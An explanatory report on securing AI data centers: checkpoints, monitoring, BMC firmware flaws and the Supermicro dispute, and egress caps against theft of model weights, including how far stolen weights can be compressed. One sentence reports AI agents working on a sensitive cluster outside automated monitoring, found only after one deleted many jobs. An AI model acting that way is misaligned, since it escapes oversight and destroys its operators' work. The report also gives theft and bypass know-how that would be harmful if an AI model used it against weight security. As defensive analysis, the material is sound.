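A job that rarely saves checkpoints loses more work when something breaks, but frequent saves take time away from training. If a checkpoint takes one minute to save and the job fails once a day, the formula gives an interval of about 54 minutes. If the job fails every hour, the interval drops to 11 minutes, or about 130 checkpoints a day. Unreliable hardware therefore leaves the operator with more copies of the weights to guard or delete. Better recovery methods can reduce the need for frequent checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson described one in which the surviving machines redo only the lost part of the step, so the job doesn't have to go back to a checkpoint.

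Many people and programs have a reason to read these files. A restarted job needs the latest checkpoint, researchers test intermediate versions, and another team copies the finished weights to inference servers. Storage administrators and backup software may have access to all of the files. Most of these readers don't need permanent permission. Large AI data centers often use object storage, where storing and fetching an object are separate operations, so an operator can let a running job store checkpoints but not fetch them. The scheduler then grants permission to fetch a checkpoint only after it records a crash.

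Someone with write access to a checkpoint can sabotage the model, because the next restart will load the altered version. The storage service can guard against this by calculating a digital fingerprint of each file when the job saves it and checking that the fingerprint still matches before a restart. The fingerprints have to be stored where the attacker can't edit them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs. Using it for checkpoints would also protect against an attacker who tries to delete them all, but the operator would then have copies of the model that it couldn't quickly delete.

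Data centers that serve several customers, or tenants, also have to keep each tenant's files separate. Each tenant should have its own storage area and encryption keys, so that one mistaken permission doesn't expose readable weights. Guo and Tomlinson also warned about data left in an accelerator's memory between jobs. A shared accelerator stays on between jobs, so unless the operator clears its memory, the next tenant may be able to read data left by the last one.

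Tenants that are separated from each other may still be unable to trust the operator. Guo and Tomlinson called this a three-way "trust dilemma": users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to worry about malicious code from either. If the operator controls the encryption keys, encryption protects tenants from each other but not from the operator.

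### Telling a break-in from a breakdown

Staff at the security operations center in NIST's management zone monitor networks and computers, rather than the cameras and door alarms monitored at Google's. They collect records of who logs in, which data and models those users open, how programs communicate with one another, and what customers ask the model. Guo and Tomlinson included AI agents among the insiders to watch, because agents act on their own with permissions somebody gave them.

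To detect abnormal traffic, staff need to know what normal traffic looks like, and it looks different in a training cluster than in an office. Hundreds of machines sending data to one server at the same moment would look like an attack in an office, but Huang and colleagues described this as a routine part of training at ByteDance. RDMA transfers are smooth and continuous, according to *RDMACell* (2026), but many start together, so the network as a whole has short, intense bursts. Reads of training data and regular checkpoint writes add to this traffic.

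Regular traffic should make theft easier to detect, since a training server has little reason to contact an unfamiliar machine and a checkpoint should go to the same place each time. But Guo and Tomlinson wrote that hardware in these facilities fails daily and sometimes hourly. After a failure, the scheduler may bring in replacement servers that open new connections and read an entire copy of the model, which could look much like a theft in the network traffic.

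Suppose a cluster restores a checkpoint ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, and a thief copies a checkpoint once that year. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary restores will raise about 37 false alarms that year, even if it never misses a theft. Staff who have traced 20 alarms in a row to broken servers may not look closely at the next one.

Checking traffic against the scheduler's records works better than judging it by appearance. If a machine reads a checkpoint, the system can look up whether the scheduler recorded a crash and chose that machine as a replacement. If either record is missing, staff have good reason to investigate. The method depends on the scheduler's records being trustworthy, which is another reason to protect the management zone most carefully.

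Sabotage is harder to recognize because an attacker who subtly alters a training run may leave the same signs as a defective chip. Defective chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, a problem known as silent data corruption. Google looks for them with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Repeating a suspicious calculation on a different machine can also help. If the error occurs on only one chip, a defect is more likely, though someone could have tampered with that chip.

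Disconnecting one server, even on a justified suspicion, can stop the whole job, and an hour's pause on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators wastes 100,000 accelerator-hours. The operator should therefore decide in advance who may halt a run and on what evidence. Encryption can also limit what staff can monitor. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's confidential computing mode disables detailed monitoring of the accelerator, because an attacker could use the same measurements to learn secrets.

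### Where the standards stop

Guo and Tomlinson covered only the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related NIST project. An operator could follow all their advice and still have an unguarded gate or a cooling system exposed to the internet. They described attacks through suppliers and by insiders, but not how to vet suppliers or employees.

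NIST has started work on some other areas of data center security. The program for its *Securing AI Data Center* workshop, held on July 22 and 23, included construction, operational technology (OT), supply chains, and physical and personnel security. In September the agency released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which now covers building automation. That guide is for every industry, from water plants to railways, and doesn't replace one written for AI data centers.

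Five months before NIST's draft, the Foundation for American Innovation reviewed widely used general standards, including NIST's main catalog of security controls and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. It looked for assumptions that fail in a data center that trains frontier models. It considered only sites with one owner and one tenant, so the conflicts between tenants that concerned NIST don't arise. It concluded that the standards remain useful but were not designed for AI training. NIST's draft fills some of the six gaps the Foundation identified.

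| Gap in general standards | Treatment in NIST's July draft |
|---|---|
| Most traffic stays inside the cluster, where firewalls don't inspect it | Describes the traffic; offers zero trust in general terms, with no specific protection for the interconnect |
| Control of the management network gives control of the cluster | Describes threats to BMCs and firmware; recommends a hardware root of trust |
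| Buyers depend on a few suppliers of hardware and firmware | Describes the threats; leaves supply chain security to the related project |
| Checkpoints are copies of the model | Discusses them mainly as a means of recovery |
| Monitoring can't keep up, and stopping a run is expensive | Recommends extensive monitoring; no advice on when to stop a run |
| Spies may exploit physical access or signals leaking from equipment | Leaves physical security to the related project |

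As an interim measure, the foundation's analysts recommended an overlay, which adapts an existing set of controls to a particular kind of system. In May, NIST (2026) published an overlay for supercomputers that adjusts 60 controls, and Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on it. But it starts from NIST's "moderate" set of controls, while the analysts advised starting from the stricter "high-impact" set. The stricter set is better for a model that a foreign state might want to steal.

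They also asked for a shared vocabulary of AI security incidents and for response plans for weight theft, altered checkpoints and sabotaged training. This work is at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026), which uses "SI" for superintelligence, reports views from a meeting of more than 400 people and lists new resources for model developers as future work.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) judged that adding controls to a general-purpose design "has limited upside," though their short presentation has no measurements to support this. They started instead from the losses a hostile state could cause and removed every function the data center could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site, tight limits on what enters the building, and users who accept delays. A company couldn't run an online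 service from such a building, and its researchers couldn't change their training code every day. The design would suit a small number of highly sensitive jobs, but commercial data centers will have to keep adding controls to networks that their customers and engineers need to use.

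## Supermicro: the disputed implant and the firmware flaws

Supermicro, based in San Jose, California, makes servers and server boards, including many of the machines that hold AI accelerators. In October 2018, Bloomberg reporters Robertson and Riley (2018), in *The Big Hack*, accused Chinese spies from a military unit of adding tiny chips to Supermicro's boards during manufacturing. According to their article, US investigators eventually found almost 30 affected companies, including Apple and Amazon.

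No independent investigator has publicly confirmed the story, and Bloomberg has never withdrawn it. The alleged chips worked through the baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer that controls a server from below its operating system. Researchers have since found serious, undisputed flaws in BMCs, and attackers have exploited at least one.

### The chip Bloomberg described

In 2015, Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, a video-software company whose servers Supermicro assembled. Robertson and Riley reported that testers examining the servers that year had found a chip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that wasn't in the board's design.

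A chip that small can't hold much code, but it wouldn't need much if it were connected to the BMC. Each time a BMC starts, it loads its software from a flash memory chip. An implant on the wiring between them could alter a few instructions as they passed. The altered BMC could then download a larger program from an outside computer and use its access to the server to take it over.

At a hacker conference in Germany that December, the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a similar implant on a Supermicro board. He showed that such an implant could work, but not that anyone had installed one in a factory.

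### Denials and missing evidence

Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all rejected the story. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that it had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards in any Elemental or Amazon system. It also denied taking part in a government investigation. Apple denied the claims in a letter to Congress and then demanded a retraction, according to Fortune (2018). Bloomberg stood by its reporting, citing more than 100 interviews and 17 sources, including government officials and company insiders.

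Although companies have obvious reasons to deny an embarrassing breach, these denials were unusually specific, and a listed company that misleads Congress and its investors takes a large legal risk. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, but neither agency claimed to have examined the boards.

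Bloomberg never produced an altered board, a photograph of the actual chip, a copy of its code or a record of its network traffic. *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (Schneier on Security, 2018), by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, called the attack plausible but doubted that it had happened. Schneier argued that if spies had put chips on boards in large numbers, somebody would have published a photograph by then, and that spies have easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. His first argument is strong against bulk sabotage of thousands of servers, which is how Weaver's *The China SuperMicro Hack* (2018) summarized the claim, but it would be much weaker against a claim about five boards.

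Other reporters couldn't confirm the story either. Security journalist Brian Krebs wrote on Krebs on Security (2018) that he had heard similar allegations earlier that year and "tried mightily" to verify them without success, though he didn't think his failure should count against Bloomberg. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer quoted in Bloomberg's article, was more troubled, and later told the podcast *Risky Business* that the reported attack closely matched hypothetical examples he had given one of its reporters.

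Supermicro had its boards audited, and the auditors found no malicious chips. The company still moved manufacturing out of China, according to CCDCOE's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research center.

In February 2021 the same reporters returned with Bloomberg's *The Long Hack*, based on interviews with more than 50 people. They described three incidents:

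- In 2010 the US Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending data about military networks to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines.
- In 2014 Intel discovered that hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from Supermicro's update site.
- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip on Supermicro boards.

The FBI had reportedly begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012, according to Data Center Dynamics. Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's second article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the National Security Agency (NSA) as saying it couldn't confirm that the incident Bloomberg had asked about ever occurred. Hackett (2021) argued in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* that the article left the dispute unresolved.

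The first two incidents are easier to believe than the third because they don't require an added chip. Hidden startup code and infected updates are known techniques, and they leave nothing unusual for an inspector to see on the board. No altered board has turned up in eight years, so the chip probably didn't exist, at least on the scale Bloomberg reported.

### Tampering in transit

The best-documented case of tampering with hardware deliveries involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 that Edward Snowden had leaked. In it, an NSA manager described intercepting servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, a practice called interdiction. Staff took the equipment to a secret site, installed implants and sent the repackaged boxes on to the customer. A photograph showed workers opening a box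 from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. One implant first contacted the NSA several months after installation, so a few weeks of testing on arrival might not have revealed it.

Interdiction lets a spy agency choose its victim, alter only a few machines and avoid recruiting anyone at a factory. A factory attack reaches more buyers, but the attacker may not know where each board will end up, and each additional altered board raises the chance of discovery. AI companies are easier targets for interdiction than most customers because their very large orders are shipped to well-known addresses.

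In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch illegal diversion to China. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips. Investigators hid most of the trackers in the packaging, but some were reportedly inside the servers themselves. A location tracker doesn't need any connection to the server's electronics, so this is not evidence of spying on data. But someone who can open a server to hide a tracker could also add a more harmful device. Resellers found and removed some of the trackers, and according to court papers in a US smuggling case that month, one suspect told another to look for them carefully.

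Two weeks earlier, on July 31, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American experts had called Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its security chief, David Reber, added that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. The Reuters report doesn't support China's accusation, because hiding a tracker in a box is different from designing a backdoor into a chip.

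### What a BMC can do

A BMC has its own processor, memory, operating system and user accounts. According to *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Moore, 2026), it starts as soon as the server has electricity, before anyone switches the server on, and keeps running after the server shuts down. An administrator logged in to it can watch the screen, type on a virtual keyboard, choose what the server starts from, cut its power and replace its firmware, the basic software stored on the hardware. Researchers showed that in some older HPE and Dell servers, the BMC could read part of the main memory without the operating system detecting it. Model weights pass through main memory on their way to the accelerators.

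*A Historic First*, a post by the firmware security company Eclypsium, warns that an intruder who controls a BMC could also destroy components with excessive voltage or force servers to restart endlessly until someone reaches them in person. On a shared management network, the intruder might use one compromised BMC to do this to thousands of machines.

Antivirus programs run in the operating system above the BMC and may not detect any of this. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the drives doesn't help either, because the BMC's firmware is on a separate flash chip. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) also notes that responsibility for BMCs can fall between the infrastructure team, which needs them to work, and the security team, which may not monitor them.

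### Starting a server safely

Secure startup is a chain of checks, each of which depends on the one before. Designs vary, but a well-protected server starts roughly like this:

1. **Root of trust.** When the BMC gets power, it first runs a small piece of code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code, or memory beside it, holds the means to recognize the manufacturer's public key.
2. **Signature check.** The manufacturer has signed the approved firmware with a private key that it keeps secret. The BMC calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the firmware in its flash chip and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If even one bit has changed, the check fails and the BMC should stop or load a clean backup.
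3. **BMC firmware.** A small program called the bootloader runs first. It should check the BMC's operating system before starting it, and that system should check the management software.
4. **Server firmware.** When an administrator or scheduler turns the server on, its main processor goes through similar checks on its own firmware, known as UEFI.
5. **Operating system.** UEFI checks and starts the operating system's loader, which checks the rest.
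6. **Attestation.** Throughout steps 4 and 5, the server records the hash of each program in a security chip before running it. A verification service then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number along with the record, and the service compares the record with a list of approved values before letting the server join the cluster.

Software can't simply rewrite the record in step 6, because the security chip only updates it with this calculation:

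new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

A malicious program can add entries after it starts, but it can't remove the entry made before it ran. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old, clean answer.

The chain fails if any step is missing. If the BMC checks only its bootloader, an attacker can change the operating system that loads next. Attestation of the main server may also not cover the BMC at all, so the BMC needs its own measurements. Guo and Tomlinson noted that attacks on UEFI become feasible after someone takes over the BMC or rents a whole physical server.

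### The AMI flaw that attackers used

AMI, an American firmware company, sells BMC software called MegaRAC to many server makers. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it that let an attacker skip the login and get full administrative control. The flaw scored 10.0 on the standard 10-point severity scale, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. SecurityWeek reported that MegaRAC is in millions of devices from makers including Dell, Lenovo and Nvidia, though Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo.

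On June 25 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw to appear there. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw, gives federal agencies until July 16 to fix it or stop using the product. The record lists no attackers or victims, so it provides no evidence that anyone used the flaw against an AI data center.

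AMI had released a fix in March, but operators couldn't always install it right away because AMI supplies the software to server makers, which adapt and test it for their own boards before passing it on. More than three months passed between the disclosure and CISA's listing. An operator with old firmware and a reachable BMC would have been exposed throughout that time, and possibly earlier.

There had also been real attacks on BMCs before this. Moore's history includes JungleSec, ransomware that infected servers through their BMCs in 2018, and iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE's BMC firmware in 2021. iLOBleed could wipe a server's disks, and it survived firmware updates by faking their installation.

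### Supermicro's three attempts at a fix

A separate flaw in Supermicro's BMC software could let altered firmware updates pass the signature check. Nvidia's offensive security team found the flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly, a firmware security company, then found a way around the fix.

Ivanov (2025) explained in *Broken Trust* that the BMC used a table inside the update file to decide which parts the signature should cover. An attacker who could change the table could therefore influence what the BMC checked. Binarly found a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards. On one of them, Binarly also bypassed the root of trust, because at startup the BMC verified only the bootloader, not the operating system.

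Supermicro patched both problems, but Binarly bypassed both patches. The next patches came out in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that these worked, after more than a year and three rounds of updates, but still had two concerns. Supermicro hadn't replaced the keys it used to sign firmware, and on one board the new checks ran inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already controlled the BMC might get around them.

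Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* rated the two flaws from 2025 at 7.2 out of 10. The company gave the two from 2026 the same score and reported no known malicious use of any of the four. The scores are lower than AMI's because an attacker first needs administrative access to the BMC. This requirement offers some protection against a stranger on the internet, but much less against someone who handles the server before delivery or has rented it. Malicious firmware installed by such a person could remain when the next owner or tenant takes over. The affected products include boards for GPU servers.

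### New findings in 2026

In August 2026 Moore, who runs the security company runZero, published a scan of the public internet that found 83,659 BMCs, in servers of every kind. A competent AI company is unlikely to leave its BMCs exposed like this, so his findings about internal networks are more relevant to AI clusters.

Some boards let the BMC share a network port with the server. An operator may believe that its BMCs are on a separate management network when some are also reachable through the ordinary one. Moore found that a command can switch certain models between a shared port and a separate one, so checking the cables isn't enough to confirm that the BMCs are isolated.

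He also described an internal connection over which accelerators, network cards and power supplies report to the BMC. On the designs he examined, the BMC doesn't verify the identity of these components. A counterfeit or second-hand part could therefore attack the BMC from inside the case, without any change to the main board.

Moore's team examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors with language models, using 38 billion tokens in a month. The team confirmed 123 findings and drafted 35 security advisories. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Supermicro, AMI, Dell, HPE and OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC system, among the affected products. runZero is withholding the technical details until vendors have had time to respond. TechSpot noted that many of the weaknesses Moore identified in 2013 are still present. With AI, a small team of researchers or attackers can now search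 for flaws across most of the industry.

Nvidia's machines have had flaws too. GCVE (2025) records one in the GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let someone with administrative access to the BMC also gain control of a second controller, used for the accelerators. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Binarly had found six flaws in U-Boot, a bootloader common in BMCs. Two of them could let an attacker run code before U-Boot has checked the signature on the software it loads, which would defeat step 3 of the startup sequence. Cyber Security News (2026) listed U-Boot flaws in Nvidia's DGX B200, an eight-accelerator server, among the known issues that operators should patch.

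Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centers and built nine working attacks. Such testing is useful because few customers have the skill or legal access to do it.

### What each defense would have caught

Spies can alter a circuit board, change its firmware or exploit a bug in the code, and no single check covers all three. The table compares six defenses. Its column for the alleged chip assumes that Bloomberg described the chip correctly.

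| Defense | Alleged Supermicro chip | NSA interdiction | US trackers | AMI flaw | Supermicro update flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a sample of servers | Only if the sample includes an altered board | Probably not | Often | No | No |
| X-ray | Probably, with a trusted image for comparison | Added hardware only | Yes, if the whole shipment is scanned | No | No |
| Supplier controls | Might prevent it | Might make targeting harder | No | Could speed up the fix | Could speed up the fix |
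| Signed firmware | Yes, if the BMC checks the code it actually runs | Altered firmware only | No | No | No, this check was the one that failed |
| Isolated management network | Could block its outside contact | Could block some implants' outside contact | No | Would keep out most attackers | Would make access harder |
| Replacing firmware on arrival | No | Would remove many firmware implants | No | Yes, once a fix existed | Would remove planted firmware |

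**Sample inspection** is much better at detecting mass tampering than a targeted attack. If spies altered 1,000 boards in a shipment of 10,000, opening 30 at random would give the buyer a 96% chance of finding at least one. If they altered only 10, opening 100 would give about a 10% chance, and reaching 95% would require opening about 2,600. These figures assume that inspectors always recognize an altered board, which is optimistic. Supermicro's audit is therefore good evidence against widespread tampering but can't rule out a handful of altered boards.

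X-rays can reveal a part hidden under another component or between the layers of a board. Inspectors need an image of a trusted board for comparison, and legitimate changes between production batches cause false alarms. X-rays also can't show what firmware a chip contains, and they may not distinguish a genuine chip from a malicious one in an identical package.

**Supplier controls** start with knowing who made each part and who handled it. IAPS urged governments to map which data center components come from China and move production to more trusted countries. Guo and Tomlinson warned that demand for AI hardware has produced a rushed and poorly secured supply chain, so new factories aren't necessarily safer. Moving production also wouldn't have stopped the NSA, which altered equipment after it left the factory. Cisco later offered to ship to unrelated addresses for some sensitive customers,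 which makes interception harder but isn't practical for truckloads of AI servers. Buyers can more easily use numbered seals and supervised transport, and require firmware support and prompt notice of flaws in their contracts. The SL5 draft standard also includes supplier controls, and power and cooling equipment needs similar care.

A valid firmware signature shows who approved the code but doesn't show that the code is secure. The vulnerable version of MegaRAC was genuine AMI software, so even a perfect signature check would have accepted it. The check must also cover the same copy of the firmware that the BMC runs. Otherwise, a chip on the wiring could supply clean code for the check and altered code afterwards.

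**Replacing firmware on arrival** removes whatever someone planted during manufacture or shipping, but if the operator updates the firmware through the BMC itself, an implant like iLOBleed can fake the result. It is safer to write a known good copy directly to the flash chip with external equipment, then read it back and compare hashes. At 15 minutes a server, 10,000 servers would take 2,500 hours of work, which is affordable for a cluster that costs billions of dollars. Cloud providers need to repeat the check whenever a whole server changes tenants, because altered BMC firmware can remain there for the next customer, as Eclypsium demonstrated on a rented server in 2019.

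**An isolated management network** is the most useful of the six against undiscovered flaws, because it limits who can reach a BMC. Administrators connect through a few monitored machines, each BMC can talk to those machines but not to its neighbors, and nothing on the network can open a connection to the internet. The operator should also disable shared ports and restrict the link between each server and its own BMC, since an intruder who has taken over the server may attack the BMC through that link. The chip Bloomberg described needed to fetch the rest of its code from outside. Without a route to the internet, it would have had little code to run, and its attempts to connect would have given the operator a reason to open that server.

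## Anthropic's limit on outbound data

Isolating the management network closes one route for data to leave a data center, but a commercial model still has to send answers to its customers. The operator can't block this traffic, but it can set an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had placed egress limits on the systems holding its model weights.

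The limits were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 isn't the same as level 3 on RAND's scale. Anthropic designed it to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or employees who have or can request access to the systems that process weights.

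### What Anthropic disclosed

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Many followed established practice, but the company called its limits on outbound data experimental and "preliminary." To impose these limits, engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems, which also helped them detect and respond to intrusions. Security systems can block unusually heavy outbound traffic.

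In the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very hard to copy a model undetected, even after breaking deep into its systems. The limits in May 2025 were evidently not yet that low.

Anthropic didn't publish the rate, how much ordinary traffic passes under it, which equipment enforces it or how many systems are exempt. Keeping the rate secret is reasonable, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it. But the secrecy means nobody outside the company can calculate how long a theft would take.

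Later documents add little about the limits. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls, described them as "network-level," and gave the size of its weights as "multi-terabyte." Another of the ten closes an easy way around a cap by preventing anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, the limits were still among the ten controls in August. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have known gaps.

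Anthropic also described the limits as a step toward air-gapped networks. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of security targets. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to put some inference systems into isolated environments soon.

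The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea, and proposes a physical bandwidth limit around the systems that hold a developer's most sensitive weights. OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind contributed to the draft, but contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it, and their involvement isn't evidence that either company caps its own traffic.

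### How a cap buys time

A page of text takes up a few kilobytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A limit on outbound data can therefore make copying the weights very slow without noticeably delaying text for the people reading it.

Transferring a model out of the building takes as long as the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. At 1 megabyte per second, a 2-terabyte model takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

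If the operator has a 5% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance of missing it for all 23 days is 0.95^23, or about 30%. If the thief first shrinks the file to a sixteenth of its size, the transfer takes only 1.4 days, and the chance of missing it rises to about 93%. The cap gives staff more time to notice the theft, but they still have to cut the connection before the transfer finishes.

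This calculation assumes that each day brings an independent chance of detection, which favors the defender. If the monitoring tools have a blind spot, a thief who is in it on the first day will probably still be in it on the 23rd. According to the blogger's summary, AI agents at Anthropic were working on a sensitive cluster outside the company's automated monitoring, and staff discovered them only because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. Someone slowly copying weights wouldn't cause such obvious damage.

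In another respect, the calculation understates the defender's chances, because a thief can't use all the permitted bandwidth without crowding out customers. A reader of Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) pointed out that someone would surely notice if every request failed for a day. If customers normally use 60% of a 1-megabyte-per-second cap, the thief has 0.4 megabytes per second left. Copying the full model then takes 58 days, and the thief's chance of escaping notice falls to 5%.

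### How far a thief could shrink the file

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version has to work well and respond quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy if further training can repair it later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller a thief could therefore make the file.

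They also published a simple model of a theft from a server that answers the public's requests:

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

chance of escaping notice = (1 − p)^T

- **T** is the number of days the theft takes.
- **M** is the size of the model in bits.
- **c** is the fraction of that size left after compression.
- **E** is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- **N** is the number of user accounts the thief controls.
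- **s** is the share of the data sent to those accounts that he can use for the theft.
- **p** is the chance of detection per day.

Brown and colleagues defined c as the "multiplicative reduction" in size, which could lead a reader to enter 32 for a file that is 32 times smaller. The correct value is 1/32, which they used. With 32, the calculation would wrongly show compression slowing the theft.

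The compression tests used two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen2-7B (7 billion). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Approximate size | MMLU score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
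| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | Full | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| Compressed | 2.03 | 1/8 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| Compressed | 1.15 | 1/14 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| Compressed | 0.58 | 1/28 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | Full | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| Compressed | 3.01 | 1/5 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| Compressed | 2.26 | 1/7 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| Compressed | 1.5 | 1/11 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

The best result came from the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which lost only 1.6 points on the exam. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, though Brown and colleagues called it 16-fold. They also reported no loss of performance, but the model got worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means that its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose by about 50%.

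The larger model did worse. Compressed to a seventh of its size, it lost more than nine points, and at an eleventh it lost 22. But it was retrained on only 50 million tokens to recover lost performance, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress. A state that had stolen a frontier model could do far more retraining than either model received.

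Brown and colleagues also suggested, by extrapolation, that Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. The compressed weights matched the originals very closely, but they didn't have the resources to fully evaluate how the compressed model performed, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee a useful model. The "100×" in the paper's abstract therefore has much weaker support than the 14-fold result. The study also didn't test any model close to the size of today's best.

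A defender should still plan for a 16-fold reduction, because underestimating compression is much worse than setting the cap somewhat too low. But the achievable reduction depends on the model's starting precision. Many companies serve models at 8 or 4 bits per parameter, and compressing a 4-bit file to 1.15 bits per parameter shrinks it only about 3.5-fold.

The study tried three ways to make theft more difficult or easier to trace. One was training a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress, and lowering the cap on outbound data by a tenth would hinder theft as much. Another was regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces copied at different times wouldn't fit together. This worked less well than hoped because an attacker can undo much of the rearrangement.

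A hidden watermark was more promising. It took a tenth of a second to add, survived further training, and could record which server a copy came from and when. This helps investigators after a theft but doesn't prevent one. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark.

### Choosing the number

An operator can use the same formula to set a cap. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of being detected each day, and the operator wants the thief's chance of escaping notice to be at most 10%. The transfer must then take at least 45 days. A 2-terabyte model shrunk 16-fold is 125 gigabytes, so the cap has to be about 2.8 gigabytes a day, or 32 kilobytes per second.

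Brown and colleagues assumed that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. A cap of 2.8 gigabytes would serve only 93,000 such people. The operator can serve more if other conditions hold:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Daily cap | Text users served |
|---|---|---|
| The thief can use all outbound traffic | 2.8 GB | 93,000 |
| He can use only a tenth of it | 28 GB | 930,000 |
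| The daily chance of detection is 20%, not 5% | 121 GB | 4 million |
| The operator compresses its text to a tenth of its size | 121 GB | 40 million |

The third row shows why monitoring deserves as much money as the cap. Raising the daily chance of detection from 5% to 20% cuts the time needed from 45 days to about 10, so four times as much traffic can leave with the same protection.

The fourth row is realistic for ordinary conversation. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, compressed chatbot answers to about 9% or 10% of their original size without losing a word. They used a language model to predict the text, so only the unpredictable parts took up much space. A less sensitive model outside the protected area can reverse the process, so the valuable weights can stay inside.

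Rinberg and colleagues went further by asking a model to rewrite its answers briefly, which reduced text on mathematics and coding problems to about 3% of its original size. In their most extreme scheme, a weak model outside the protected area drafts an answer, then improves it using ten yes-or-no replies from the strong model inside. The scheme closed only 7% to 38% of the performance gap between the two models on harder tests, and they said it wasn't ready for production.

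Even 40 million users may be too few. Together they would receive about 1.2 terabytes of uncompressed text a day, close to Rinberg and colleagues' rough estimate of 1 terabyte for OpenAI's total output. People who use AI agents also receive far more than ten pages a day. In an informal count, about 20 AI safety researchers together generated roughly 5 gigabytes of output a week, or about 36 megabytes per person per day. At that rate, the limit in the last row of the table would be enough for only about 34,000 people.

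An operator can divide the traffic among several data centers and give each a lower cap. But every site that serves the model holds a full copy, so a thief who has broken into ten sites could take a different tenth of the model from each. Tight caps are therefore much easier to use on a training cluster, or on a model with few customers, than on a popular service.

### Where to enforce it

A cap is cheapest to implement in software on the server that holds the weights, where it can also set different limits for different programs. But the cap is meant to protect against an intruder who has taken control of that server, and such an intruder can turn it off.

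A switch or firewall outside the server avoids this problem. But administrators can change its settings remotely, so anyone who takes over the management network can raise the limit. Anthropic's phrase "network-level" could mean such a device, a cloud provider's network settings or something stronger.

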